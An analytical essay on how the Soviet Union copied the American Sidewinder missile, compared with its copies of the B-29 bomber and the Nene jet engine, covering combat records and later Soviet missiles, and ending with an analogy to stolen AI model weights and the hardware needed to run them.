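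The Soviet Union had advantages over China in experience, industry, political stability and the importance its leaders gave to the missile, and there are too few countries to compare to separate the effects of these four differences. A proper test would need a country with Soviet experience and Chinese politics, or one with Chinese experience and Soviet politics. Czechoslovakia comes closest to the second case, because it was stable and was building its first missile of this type, but it had Soviet advice throughout. Experience and working factories probably account for most of the gap up to 1966, and politics for most of the delay after 1967. That estimate is least certain for 1962 to 1966, because a Chinese government that gave the PL-2 the same priority as the atomic bomb might have had the missile well before the Cultural Revolution began.

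## Was the missile easier to copy than a bomber or a jet engine?

The Soviet Union had copied an American bomber and a British jet engine in the 1940s. Copying the Sidewinder took far fewer people than copying the bomber, but the missile took about as long to reach squadrons.

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes how Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart, kept another on the ground for reference and continued to fly the third.

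They photographed and analysed about 105,000 parts. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings. The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) dates the first Tu-4's rollout to 28 February 1947 and its first flight to 19 May, so Tupolev met his deadline with a month to spare. But the early aircraft had overheating engines, runaway propellers and faulty landing gear, and the Tu-4 became truly operational only in 1948 and 1949.

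The bomber's fire-control system was probably the hardest part to copy. Gunners inside the pressurized cabin used it to aim distant gun turrets through analog computers. Ivan Toropov, the engineer who copied it, had already turned one unfamiliar American device into a Soviet product when his bureau copied the Sidewinder.

Tupolev avoided some of the other difficulties. The American bomber's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.59 millimetres) thick. Soviet mills couldn't produce that thickness, so he used sheets between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, depending on the strength each area needed. The finished bomber weighed only about one percent more than the original. Soviet factories couldn't make large enough tyres, so agents bought them abroad as war surplus. Tupolev used a Soviet engine instead of copying the American one. It came from a family that began with American engines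 built under licence.

To build the Tu-4 quickly, the Soviet Union spent more on it than on any earlier aviation project. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, oversaw the project, and Tupolev had already spent several years as a prisoner.

### The Nene engine

In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union some Nene turbojets, which were better than any Soviet jet engine. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau received orders to copy the Nene for mass production, according to *Hold on to your shovel, it's time to clear the snow!* by Ingenium, a Canadian museum organization. According to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500*, the purchase took place in 1947 and also included Rolls-Royce's Derwent engine and technical documentation for both engines.

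Klimov's engineers had about 40 working Nenes, enough to run some and cut up others, so they started from a much better position than the missile engineers, who had 2,000 damaged pieces. The Soviet copy of the Derwent first ran on 31 December 1947, according to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, and work on the Nene went at a similar pace.

Making the drawings was fairly quick, but the metal was a problem. A jet engine's turbine blades spin in very hot gas, which makes most metals slowly stretch, or creep. Rolls-Royce used Nimonic 80, a nickel-chromium alloy that resists creep. For the Derwent copy, Soviet metallurgists found an alloy that withstood heat as well as Nimonic 80 did but still crept. Uneven burning also cracked the combustion chambers. The Nene copy, the RD-45, also had problems with its metal, and Klimov's bureau redesigned it as the VK-1, with larger combustion chambers and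 a larger turbine. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* gives its thrust as 6,000 pounds, a fifth more than the 5,000 pounds Rolls-Royce had designed the Nene to produce.

Published accounts don't give the number of parts in the engine or the number of suppliers. The CIA's *Aircraft Engine Plant No. 45 in Moscow* reports 3,000 to 4,000 workers at one of the engine factories. That factory had begun making turbine engines in the autumn of 1946, when Soviet industry was copying German jets, so some of the workforce had practice before the British engines arrived. Rolls-Royce had even more practice, and it ran the first Nene less than six months after starting the design, probably less time than Klimov's bureau needed to copy it.

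### Four properties in one phrase

The missile seems closer than a bomber to a file of model weights because it was small and self-contained. That description combines four properties: how many parts an object has, how much it depends on other systems, how hard its materials are to make, and how much of the know-how is visible in the object. The table rates how easy each property made copying for the Soviets.

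| Property | Missile (K-13) | Bomber (Tu-4) | Engine (RD-45 and VK-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Easy: about 20 moving parts and at most 14 vacuum tubes | Hard: about 105,000 parts | Moderate: one main rotating assembly and nine combustion chambers |
| Dependence on other systems | Easy: a fighter, a rail and some wiring | Hard: large airfields, a crew of 11 and many ground staff | Moderate: an aircraft with a body wide enough to hold it |
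| Materials | Hard: the detector and the propellant | Moderate: new alloys, plastics and fabrics, but no need to copy the engine | Hard: a turbine alloy that resists creep |
| Visible know-how | Easy, except for the detector: an engineer could trace the guidance from dome to fins | Moderate: most parts were measurable, but the fire-control circuits were complex | Moderate: shapes and ingredients were visible, but not how to process the metal |

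A weapon's dependence on other systems matters more to its user than to its copier. The missile needed so little from its aircraft that a modified MiG-19 could begin test firings within four months of the order. That helped OKB-134, but it didn't make the detector any easier to build.

The materials in both the missile and the engine were hard to copy, for a similar reason. Chemists can identify the ingredients of the detector's lead sulphide or the engine's nickel alloy much more easily than they can work out how the makers treated them. Imperfect copies of the materials mattered less in the missile, though. Its Soviet propellant gave nearly the same push as the American one. A less sensitive detector shortens the range at which a missile can follow a target but doesn't make it useless, whereas a turbine blade that stretches too far can wreck the engine.

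The missile's parts also had to work only once, for less than half a minute, while a fighter's engine has to run for hundreds of hours. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. McLean was content with a guidance system that worked nine times out of ten.

### Does size explain speed?

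The bomber took about twice as long as the missile to reach its first test, a much smaller gap than their difference in size would suggest. The 2,000 or so pieces that reached Moscow came from several missiles, so the B-29 probably had at least fifty times as many parts as one Sidewinder. Yet the Tu-4 flew 23 months after Stalin's order, while the K-13 made its first guided shot after 11. The R-3S entered service 39 months after the order to copy the Sidewinder. The Tu-4 became operational 30 to 54 months after its order, so the missile may have had no advantage by that measure.

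This makes sense because different factories can copy different parts at the same time. If copying part number i takes a time tᵢ, the total labour is

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ,

which grows with the number of parts. But with enough teams, the time on the calendar is closer to

(the longest tᵢ) + (the time for assembly and testing).

The 900 factories and institutes that worked on the Tu-4 handled an average of about 117 parts each. Adding more of them would have shortened the project only until the slowest part determined how long it took. For the missile, that part was probably the seeker. Two institutes were already competing to develop it, and adding more would not have sped up the work proportionally.

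Size still matters somewhat. A larger machine takes longer to assemble and test, and it's more likely to contain at least one part that's very hard to copy. Tupolev used a Soviet engine, which spared him what might have been the B-29's hardest part to copy. The Tu-4 also had Stalin's personal attention and much of Soviet industry behind it. With the more ordinary resources of the missile project, the bomber would surely have taken far longer. The Sidewinder was small enough that a single bureau with a few partners could copy it without a national mobilization.

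### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that industrial countries once copied weapons fairly easily, but that rising complexity has made copying them very hard. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

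Every added part can interfere with those already there. A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 20 parts form 190 pairs and 105,000 form about 5.5 billion, although most pairs never affect each other. The parts also have to be far more precise. Tupolev could change the thickness of the B-29's skin without harm, but three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface of a stealth aircraft can make it visible to radar.

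According to Gilli and Gilli, a copier now needs an arms industry advanced and specialized enough to use what it steals, an ability they call absorptive capacity. Much of the know-how also exists only in the shared experience of large teams, so a spy can't take it. Their main evidence is a comparison of two cases. Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought, launched in 1906, within three to five years. China had still not matched the American F-22 stealth fighter after about twenty years of work on its own J-20, although its hackers had taken about fifty terabytes of data that included stealth fighter designs.

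"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" makes an uneven comparison, judging the German ships partly by the Battle of Jutland, ten years after the Dreadnought appeared, but the J-20 only a year or so after it entered service. The Tu-4 would also have looked like a failure that early. The paper puts the J-20's cost advantage at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices it quotes, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. Unit prices also normally exclude development, where a copier should save the most.

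The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* gives espionage more credit. It attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons mainly to better manufacturing and foreign technology, some of it stolen. This fits the absorptive capacity argument, since the stolen technology became useful as Chinese factories improved, but it also suggests that theft can be a real help to a country that is already improving. Gilli and Gilli's argument that theft cannot replace an industry is therefore more convincing than their suggestion that it saves little.

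The K-13 mostly fits their theory. They list Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could copy easily, and they call missiles "comparatively cheap and unsophisticated", although they are writing about modern ones. The Sidewinder also had no software to copy. China's difficulties with the same missile also fit the theory. Even a weapon with about 20 moving parts needed specialized gyroscopes and miniature valves, and a country that could make steel or cars could not necessarily make those.

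The Tu-4 is harder for them to explain. The B-29 had more parts than the number they give for a typical combat aircraft of the 1950s, yet the Soviet Union, still damaged by war, copied it in two years. This was probably possible because Boeing had already made the parts work together. A copier who reproduces them closely enough gets the solutions to billions of possible conflicts between parts without having to know what those conflicts were. Stalin's demand for an exact copy therefore made sense, since changing one part could force changes in others. The number of parts is a much bigger problem for a designer than for a copier, as long as the copier's factories can make each part accurately enough. They may not be able to do this for a stealth fighter, in which case the copier has to solve many of the designer's problems again.

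### Skills that never reach the drawings

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a related argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). In a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, they contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's main example is the first atomic bomb. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and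 Spinardi concluded that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons, the skill could fade until the weapons were, in effect, partly uninvented.

Something like this happened with Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads. Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States tried to make more of it after almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Repeated attempts failed, and it took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. But few records of the process survived, so some of the lost knowledge may have been the kind that people can write down. The United States eventually recovered the ability, which suggests that uninvention is more like a long delay than a permanent loss.

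An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California is good evidence that the principles of a nuclear bomb are not tacit. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design a credible bomb using only unclassified information, and they produced a design. But they did not have to manufacture anything, and MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect unwritten skill to matter a great deal in manufacturing.

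A country may also fail to build a weapon for reasons that have little to do with skill. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins its list of what a nuclear programme needs with enriched uranium or plutonium, followed by processing plants, money and a test site. Similarly, China had no gyroscope factory in 1957, so it lacked production facilities as well as skill. The Soviet Union had both the facilities and the skill, so the K-13 case can't separate their effects.

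The K-13 somewhat weakens the tacit knowledge argument. As far as the known Soviet sources show, the engineers never spoke to anyone from China Lake, yet they fired a guided missile 11 months after the order. MacKenzie and Spinardi could fairly reply that the engineers had their own skills from earlier missiles, but that would mean unwritten skill protects a design only from copiers who have no similar skill.

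Khorol's team built the seeker to the American design with methods it already knew, and the resulting missile was usable. The Soviet unit that American testers later examined tracked targets over a shorter distance than the American one. If that unit was typical, the difference suggests that the American makers knew something about detectors that the Soviet engineers had not learned from the sample.

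## What did the copy give Soviet pilots and missile designers?

The K-13 gave pilots a weapon that worked well against aircraft flying straight but poorly against aircraft that turned. It showed Soviet designers a simpler way to build a small missile, but their best later missiles owed at least as much to other design bureaus and to the K-13's failures in combat.

Nearly all the combat evidence comes from Soviet allies, who fired the R-3S in Vietnam, South Asia and the Middle East. According to Missilery.info, the pilot aimed it like a Sidewinder, pointing the whole aircraft to within a few degrees of the target while a radar or radio rangefinder measured the distance. One cockpit light came on when the target was in range, and another warned the pilot to break away if the target was too close. Pilots could also fire at parked aircraft with running engines, locomotives and boats. For practice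 they had a dummy missile with a working seeker, and a live one without a warhead, which let them fire several missiles at the same target.

### Vietnam

The best-known figures, also from Missilery.info, are for 1966, the missile's first year in Vietnam. North Vietnamese pilots fired 46 missiles and claimed 16 American aircraft with them, a success rate of 35 percent. They claimed another 41 aircraft that year with other weapons, presumably mostly guns.

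The American Sidewinder did worse in the same war. According to Young, it had hit about 60 percent of the time in tests and early combat, but by late 1968 its rate over Vietnam had fallen to 10 to 15 percent. The comparison is shaky because the 16 kills are North Vietnamese claims in a Russian account. Still, more than half of those claims would have to be false to bring the copy's rate down to the Sidewinder's, since seven hits from 46 launches is 15 percent.

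The copy may have done better because the two sides were shooting at different targets. North Vietnam had few MiG-21s, and their pilots usually came up fast behind an American formation, fired and left. Many of the Americans were on their way to bomb targets and did not know a MiG was behind them. *Nguyen Van Coc*, a web biography of a North Vietnamese pilot, describes how an F-4 pilot named Tyler heard another American report a hit from a MiG-21. Tyler was looking around for the MiG when an explosion shook his own aircraft. Two MiG-21s had shot both Americans down with R-3Ss. American pilots, by contrast, often fired at nimble MiG-17s whose pilots were watching for the launch.

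Young gives other reasons for the Sidewinder's decline. Surface-to-air missiles forced American aircraft down to medium and low altitudes, where the Sidewinder worked less well. Aircrews had little practice against small, agile fighters and often fired outside the missile's limits. Hurried ground crews also damaged missiles before they flew. Duddy (2025), in *Air-to-Air missile reliability problems during the air war over North Vietnam*, adds that the F-4 at first had no internal gun, so its crews depended entirely on missiles and often needed several to bring down one MiG.

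Young also writes that the North Vietnamese knew the Sidewinder's full specifications, and he credits Soviet espionage, though the copy would have been enough. A pilot who knew the rules for launching an R-3S also knew roughly which maneuvers an AIM-9B could not follow. The MiGs saved by that knowledge may have been worth more than the R-3S's own kills. The Americans could use their knowledge of the AIM-9B against the R-3S in the same way.

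One fight in 1972 shows the weakness in both missiles. ACIG, an air-combat history site, describes how the MiG-21 pilot Dang Ngoc Ngu survived five actual or attempted Sidewinder attacks, then turned and fired at an F-4 about 1,200 metres ahead. The missile began to guide, but the F-4 was turning hard, and the missile flew straight on. If it was closing at 300 metres per second, it needed four seconds to arrive. In that time an aircraft in a 5 g turn moves about

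½ × 49 × 4² ≈ 390 metres

away from its original line, and the missile has to follow it the whole way.

### South Asia and the Middle East

Elsewhere the R-3S's record was closer to the American one. The National Interest's *Dog Fight* reports that Indian MiG-21s fired R-3Ss at Pakistani Sabres in 1965 and missed. For the 1971 war, Missilery.info credits Indian MiG-21s with ten kills, eight of them with guns. Yet the MiG-21FL, by then the main version in India, came with only two K-13s and no gun, according to Vayu Aerospace, an Indian aviation magazine. India must have added guns before the war, which suggests it found the missile inadequate on its own.

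By another count, the R-3S shot down only one aircraft, an F-104 Starfighter, and damaged three others in at least 14 launches across the two wars. Pakistani pilots claimed six kills with the original AIM-9B in December 1971 alone. But this is weak evidence that the original was better, because we don't have the number of Sidewinders they fired.

Indian writers disagree about how well the missile performed. Indian Defence Review dates the first Indian use of air-to-air missiles to 4 December 1971, over Dhaka, which leaves out the misses of 1965. Force's *The pressing need for long range BVR missiles* describes the K-13's use in 1971 as extensive and successful, but it was neither extensive nor successful if the count of 14 is anywhere near right. During one interception of a Pakistani Sabre, both of a MiG's missiles failed to fire. By the mid-1970s India was replacing the K-13 with a French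 missile.

In a battle that Missilery.info dates to 3 November 1968, Egyptian pilots fired 13 R-3Ss to shoot down two Israeli Mirages. The site blames the pilots for manoeuvring sharply and ignoring the launch rules. Ustinov had defended the Sidewinder in 1959 by blaming the Taiwanese pilots, and Young partly blames American crews for the results over Vietnam. These explanations may all be true, but when pilots in several air forces have the same trouble, the rules are probably unsuited to combat. A pilot had to stay within 2 g to launch, while a MiG-21 could pull 8 g in a dogfight.

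| User and missile | When | Fired | Claimed kills | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, AIM-9B | 24 September 1958 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| North Vietnam, R-3S | 1966 | 46 | 16 | 35% |
| United States, Sidewinder | Vietnam, 1965–1968 | – | – | 10–15% |
| Egypt, R-3S | 3 November 1968 | 13 | 2 | 15% |
| India, R-3S | 1965 and 1971 | at least 14 | 1 or 2 | at most 14% |
| Iraq, R-3S | 1980–1983 | about 200 | very few | very low |

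Surprise fits the pattern better than any difference between the two missiles does. In the two best rows, pilots attacked people who had never heard of the weapon or did not see it coming. The copy had the same trouble as the AIM-9B with sun, cloud and hard turns, and it too worked only from behind. According to Missilery.info, even the heavier Soviet warhead was too weak.

The Soviet Union's customers were still using the K-13 in the early 1980s, long after its makers should have replaced it. In August 1981 a Libyan pilot fired one head-on at an American F-14, though it had almost no chance of hitting from that angle. It missed, and within two minutes the Americans had shot down both Libyan aircraft with AIM-9Ls, a much newer Sidewinder that could attack from any direction. In June 1982 Israel destroyed more than 80 Syrian aircraft over Lebanon, many of them with the AIM-9L, and Young describes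 Syria's K-13s as hopelessly outclassed.

### The "university"

Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of Vympel, the successor to the bureau that copied the missile, said the Sidewinder had been "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" for Soviet engineers. He was talking about construction and production, not guidance theory, which Soviet engineers already had from the K-5 and the K-8. The EurAsian Times and many popular histories quote the remark, usually as proof of the broader claim that the theft taught the Soviet Union how to design missiles.

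He had good reason to be impressed, because the bureau's own experimental missiles had been larger, more complicated and much less reliable. The Sidewinder had few parts, packed tightly together.

The R-3S shows some of what the course covered. It had five compartments: the seeker, the steering gear with its power supply, the warhead, the proximity fuze and the motor. Different factories could make and test these separately, and a designer could replace one without redesigning the rest. The rollerons needed no electronics, and Missilery.info says they became a popular solution for light missiles. Designers could also see from the fin mechanism how to do without an autopilot.

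An engineer can use all of these ideas without understanding why McLean chose them. The work Soviet engineers did when they had to go beyond the sample is a better test of whether copying taught them design.

### A radar seeker without a sample

In October 1962 the Soviet government ordered a radar-guided version of the K-13, the R-3R. The fighter would aim its radar at the target and the missile would home on the echo, so the missile could attack through cloud. The US Navy had a similar Sidewinder, the AIM-9C, but there is no sign that Soviet engineers ever obtained one.

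The government wanted the missile ready for joint trials by the end of 1963. The engineers did begin unguided firings that year, but three later launches failed, and the new Sapfir radar was not ready either. People at the Mikoyan bureau, which designed the MiGs, complained that the radar should have gone first into a two-seat Yak-25, where engineers could have worked on it more easily. In the meantime, the factories had to equip new MiG-21s with a late version of the K-5. The R-3R entered service in September 1967, nearly five years after the order. (Missilery.info has the work starting in 1961 and ending in 1966, which comes to about the same length.)

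Part of the difficulty came from copying the Sidewinder's rollerons, a simple solution that still let the missile roll slowly. The roll did not matter to McLean's seeker, which had a spinning mirror. But Soviet engineers had never built a radar seeker, which has no such mirror, for a missile that rolled.

Motorola fit the AIM-9C's radar seeker into the space of the heat seeker. The Soviet R-3R was 30 to 60 centimetres longer than the R-3S, depending on the source, and about 18 kilograms heavier. This may be partly because its designers had no American model to match, but Soviet radar missiles were usually longer than their heat-seeking versions anyway. The R-3R was still more useful than the AIM-9C. The United States built only about a thousand AIM-9Cs, all for one type of fighter, while the Soviet Union armed most later versions of the MiG-21 with the R-3R.

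So the engineers could change the design, though slowly. It is impossible to tell how much of the five years was due to the missing sample, because the radar, which the missile needed to work, was also late.

### The second copy

On 28 November 1967, nine years to the day after the order to copy the first Sidewinder, Soviet engineers started work on the R-13M. By then they had newer Sidewinders from the Vietnam War to study, especially the US Navy's AIM-9D. Nitrogen cooling made its detector more sensitive, and a less blunt nose gave the missile a longer range.

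The R-13M also had a cooled seeker, from the Arsenal design office, along with a radar proximity fuze, a stronger motor and slightly larger front fins. Its maximum range was about 15 kilometres, twice that of the R-3S, and the pilot could launch it at up to 3.7 g. The cooling gas came from a new launch rail, so the missile was a little less self-contained than the one that had fallen in China. Iraqi pilots, who disliked the R-3S, thought the R-13M was clearly better.

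It entered service on 3 January 1974, 73 months after work began. That was almost twice as long as the R-3S had taken, although the engineers had more experience and again had American missiles to look at. One guess is that they obtained still newer Sidewinders along the way and kept changing the design to match, which would explain the delay.

The Soviet Union did not close the gap with the United States. The R-3S entered service five years and eight months after the Sidewinder was in full use on American carriers. According to one Soviet-side account, the Americans adopted the AIM-9D in 1967, which puts the R-13M six or seven years behind it. The AIM-9L went into production two years after the R-13M appeared. A copier who starts when the original reaches the battlefield, and then needs several years, will stay about this far behind unless the original's designers slow down.

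### The missile in the wheelbarrow

Five weeks before work on the R-13M began, thieves stole a complete Sidewinder from an air base at Neuburg, in Bavaria. Popular histories often connect the two events.

The theft is well documented. NZPA-Reuter reported two weeks later that a West German sergeant had discovered it when he went to pick parsley for his wife in a garden next to the missile sheds and found a hole in the fence and a smashed window. Federal prosecutor Ludwig Martin described the case to reporters a year later, and The New York Times' *How Spies Stole Allied Missile and Sent It to Soviet* (1968) gives his account. Wolf Diethard Knope, an air force pilot, and Josef Linowski, a Polish-born mechanic, broke into the store while a third man waited outside. They took the missile away in a wheelbarrow. It did not fit in their car, so they smashed the rear window and drove more than 100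 miles with the nose sticking out under a carpet. Then they took the missile apart and sent it to Moscow by air freight. Time named the third man as Manfred Ramminger and put the freight charge at $79.25.

The EurAsian Times says Ramminger himself sneaked in through thick fog and pushed the wheelbarrow down the whole runway, but the prosecutor said he was outside the fence. More importantly, the site claims that Soviet technicians copied the stolen missile, closed the gap with the Americans and produced the R-13M as a near-exact external copy of the US Air Force's AIM-9E.

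This is very doubtful. The AIM-9E cooled its detector electrically, while the R-13M used gas from the launch rail, as the Navy's missiles did. A West German store was also unlikely to hold an AIM-9E in 1967. No report from the time names the stolen version, but West Germany built its own Sidewinders under licence to the AIM-9B design, so the thieves most likely sent Moscow a missile that the Soviet Union had been making for years.

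Officials at the time disagreed about how much the theft mattered. According to the New York Times, a German news agency report from Washington described the Sidewinder as a fairly simple device that newer weapons had surpassed. Some Pentagon officials pointed out that Sidewinders had often failed over North Vietnam and that some had presumably been captured intact. A ranking officer called it foolish to dismiss the theft, because the stolen missile was in perfect condition and those from Vietnam were probably damaged.

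The officer had a point, because engineers can use an undamaged missile to learn how sensitive the seeker really is, which helps them design flares and other decoys. Soviet engineers had never received an undamaged one from China. But this knowledge would have helped them defend against the Sidewinder more than improve the K-13. The best evidence for a link to the R-13M is the timing, but a delay complicates even that, since the airline first sent the parcel to the wrong place and Ramminger had to ship it again. No known Soviet document or recollection mentions any benefit from the Neuburg missile.

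### The R-60

The R-60 entered service on 18 December 1973, sixteen days before the R-13M. One bureau had designed the R-60 itself, while another had developed the R-13M by improving the Sidewinder copy, so the close dates allow a rough comparison of the two approaches.

The R-60 came from Matus Bisnovat's bureau, the former OKB-4, which had made the K-8. Valka.cz's *R-60* dates the first studies to 1968. *R-60 guided missile* (2020) gives 1965 and says the designers wanted to improve on the R-3S and R-13, but the R-13M project did not begin until late 1967, so 1968 seems more likely. If the studies did begin in 1968, the new design took about as long to develop as the second copy, and possibly a little less.

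| Missile | What the designers started from | Work began | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-3S | Damaged AIM-9Bs | November 1958 | March 1962 |
| R-3R | The R-3S, without a sample of a radar seeker | October 1962 | September 1967 |
| R-13M | The R-3S and captured newer Sidewinders | November 1967 | January 1974 |
| R-60 | A new Soviet design | 1968, probably | December 1973 |
| R-73 | A new Soviet design | 1973 | 1984 |

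The comparison suggests that by 1970 having an American sample no longer saved Soviet designers much time. It is an imperfect comparison, because the R-60's uncooled detector made its seeker easier to build.

What they built was a missile for exactly the fights in which the K-13 had failed. Missilery.info's *Short range guided missile P-60* gives its weight as 43.5 kilograms, little more than half that of the R-3S. The pilot could launch it at 7 g, from as close as 250 metres. Its seeker could follow a target whose direction was changing by 35 degrees per second, about three times the limit of the AIM-9B. An aircraft crossing at 200 metres per second would escape an AIM-9B's seeker at a distance of about a kilometre. For the R-60 the corresponding distance is

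200 / 0.61 ≈ 330 metres,

where 0.61 is 35 degrees in radians. The price was a warhead of only 3 kilograms. Blitzer9856, in a forum post, calls the R-60 the first dogfight missile to enter service and places its development against the background of the Vietnam War.

The R-60 kept some of the Sidewinder's design. Much like the R-3S, it had movable fins at the front, rollerons on the rear wings, five compartments, and a turbine that made electricity from the gas of a burning charge. But it also had an autopilot, which McLean had famously done without. Bisnovat's engineers, who had not made the K-13, added one because they needed more agility. They kept the features that suited a small missile and changed what didn't meet their needs, which is good evidence that somebody had learned from the American design.

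It is less clear how well the R-60 worked in combat. Missilery.info gives a calculated 90 percent chance that a single R-60M, a later version, would destroy its target, and reports hits in the exhaust nozzles of enemy aircraft over Lebanon in 1982. The Sidewinder did much worse in combat than in tests, so the R-60M's real figure was probably well below 90 percent. Syria's losses that summer don't suggest that the R-60 made much difference.

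### The R-73 and the Germans

The R-73 was the first of these missiles whose capabilities Western air forces wanted to copy. Vympel began developing it in 1973, and it formally entered service in 1984. It weighed 105 kilograms and its body was 165 millimetres across, so it no longer used the five-inch tube. Its cooled seeker could pick up a target as much as 40 degrees to the side of the missile's nose. The pilot could aim the seeker by looking at the target through a helmet-mounted sight, while a pilot with an R-3S had to point the whole aircraft.

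Western analysts underestimated the R-73 until 1990, when a reunified Germany inherited East Germany's MiG-29s and their missiles. The R-73 manoeuvred much better than the newest Sidewinder and was better at finding and following a target. The German air force then flew the MiGs in exercises against American F-16s. According to Aviation Week's *Luftwaffe MiG Pilots Effective With Archer*, the MiG pilots used the helmet sight and the R-73 to get the first simulated shot in most close encounters. The F-16s eventually outmanoeuvred the MiGs in 60 percent of cases, so the MiG pilots' advantage came from the missile and the sight, not the aircraft. The pilots fired no missiles, so the exercises could not show how often the R-73 would have hit.

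The discovery pushed Western countries into developing new missiles. Britain's ASRAAM entered service in 1998 and the German-led IRIS-T in 2005. The United States developed the AIM-9X, with its own helmet sight. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *Testing the Sidewinder coupled with Joint Helmet-Mounted Cueing System* records a successful joint test in September 2000, in which an F-15 destroyed an unmanned Phantom over the China Lake range. The R-73 had entered Soviet service sixteen years earlier. In this one kind of weapon, the Soviet Union had gone from about six years behind to well over a decade ahead.

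The K-13 probably gave the R-73's designers habits of construction and the belief that a missile for ordinary fighters should be small, unlike the K-8. They worked at Vympel, the bureau that had sorted the 1958 wreckage, and its engineers had spent fifteen years making and modifying the Sidewinder by the time they began the R-73. Sokolovskiy's remark shows that at least one of them thought this experience mattered, though it doesn't establish that the R-73's design came directly from the wreckage.

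But the features that impressed the Germans and Americans were not in any Sidewinder that Soviet engineers are known to have examined. Young credits the defeat over Lebanon in 1982 with spurring new Soviet missiles, but work on the R-73 had started nine years earlier. Combat in Vietnam and the Middle East is a better explanation for its origin. By 1973, pilots in several countries had shown that they rarely got the steady shot from behind that the K-13 needed, and the R-60 was already an attempt to remove that requirement. The R-73's designers probably learned more from years of K-13 misses in combat than from the months they spent taking the Sidewinder apart. They had that combat experience partly because the K-13 had been so easy to export, though American pilots learned much the same from using their own AIM-9B.

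## Are stolen model weights more like the missile, the bomber or the engine?

For someone who only wants to use the model, stolen weights are most like the missile, and they are even easier to copy. Like a bomber, a model offered to millions of people needs a large system around it. Training a better model takes chips that few factories in the world can make, a problem closer to the trouble Soviet engineers had with the jet engine's alloy.

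There is no public evidence that a government has stolen a leading model's weights. The best substitutes for such a case are models whose developers published the weights, a leak in 2023, and companies that imitated a model without its weights.

### What the file holds

A language model is a long calculation on text. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. The model turns these numbers into lists of values and passes them through dozens of layers, which multiply the values by large tables of numbers called the weights. The calculation ends with a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

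A weights file normally stores each table with its name and dimensions, which show an engineer how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The names and dimensions don't fully specify what the model does between the multiplications. Developers keep those details in a program and a settings file, along with a separate list that matches tokens to numbers. A thief might get all of this or only the tables.

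| What the holder needs | Is it in the weights? | How hard it is to replace |
|---|---|---|
| The trained numbers | Yes, all of them | No need to |
| The layout of the calculation | Partly | Easy if the design resembles published ones, otherwise slow guesswork |
| The token list | No | Moderate, or easy if the developer has published it |
| Software for running the model | No | Free programs exist, but a new design may need changes to them |
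| Surrounding tools, such as web search and a place to run code | No | Moderate: ordinary programming and a lot of testing |
| Training data | Only memorized fragments | Hard |
| The training recipe, including what failed | No | Hard |
| Experienced staff | No | Hard |

Testing a guess is much quicker with a model than it was with the missile. A badly wrong setting produces gibberish within seconds, whereas the Soviet engineers often had to carry out a launch to check a guess. A slightly wrong setting is harder to detect, because the model may still write sensible text but be a little less capable, and the holder has no original to compare it with.

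The last three rows of the table resemble what copiers could not learn by examining the AIM-9B, such as how its makers prepared a sensitive detector. The Soviet Union needed that kind of know-how to produce even one working missile, whereas someone who has a model's weights needs it only to produce a different model.

Copying stolen model weights requires almost no manufacturing. A computer that writes 200 megabytes a second can copy a terabyte in less than an hour and a half, and the copy is identical to the original. The Czechoslovak planners expected each missile to take more than a worker-year to build, and no two missiles had quite the same detector.

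### How many chips does it take?

Suppose a stolen model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and that each takes up one byte. The file is then

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte.

For the model to run at a useful speed, its whole 1,000-gigabyte file has to fit in the fast memory of AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do the multiplications. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the model needs eight H200s. According to longform.social, a server with eight H200s is the most powerful inference hardware that Chinese companies can get under American export controls. The server has 1,128 gigabytes of this memory, which leaves 128 gigabytes free.

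That space fills up fast. The software stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to work them out again. In a model with 60 layers that keeps two lists of 1,024 one-byte values per layer, each token takes

2 × 60 × 1,024 ≈ 123,000 bytes,

and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 12 gigabytes. The server could hold ten such conversations at once, or slightly fewer, since other software needs some of the memory too.

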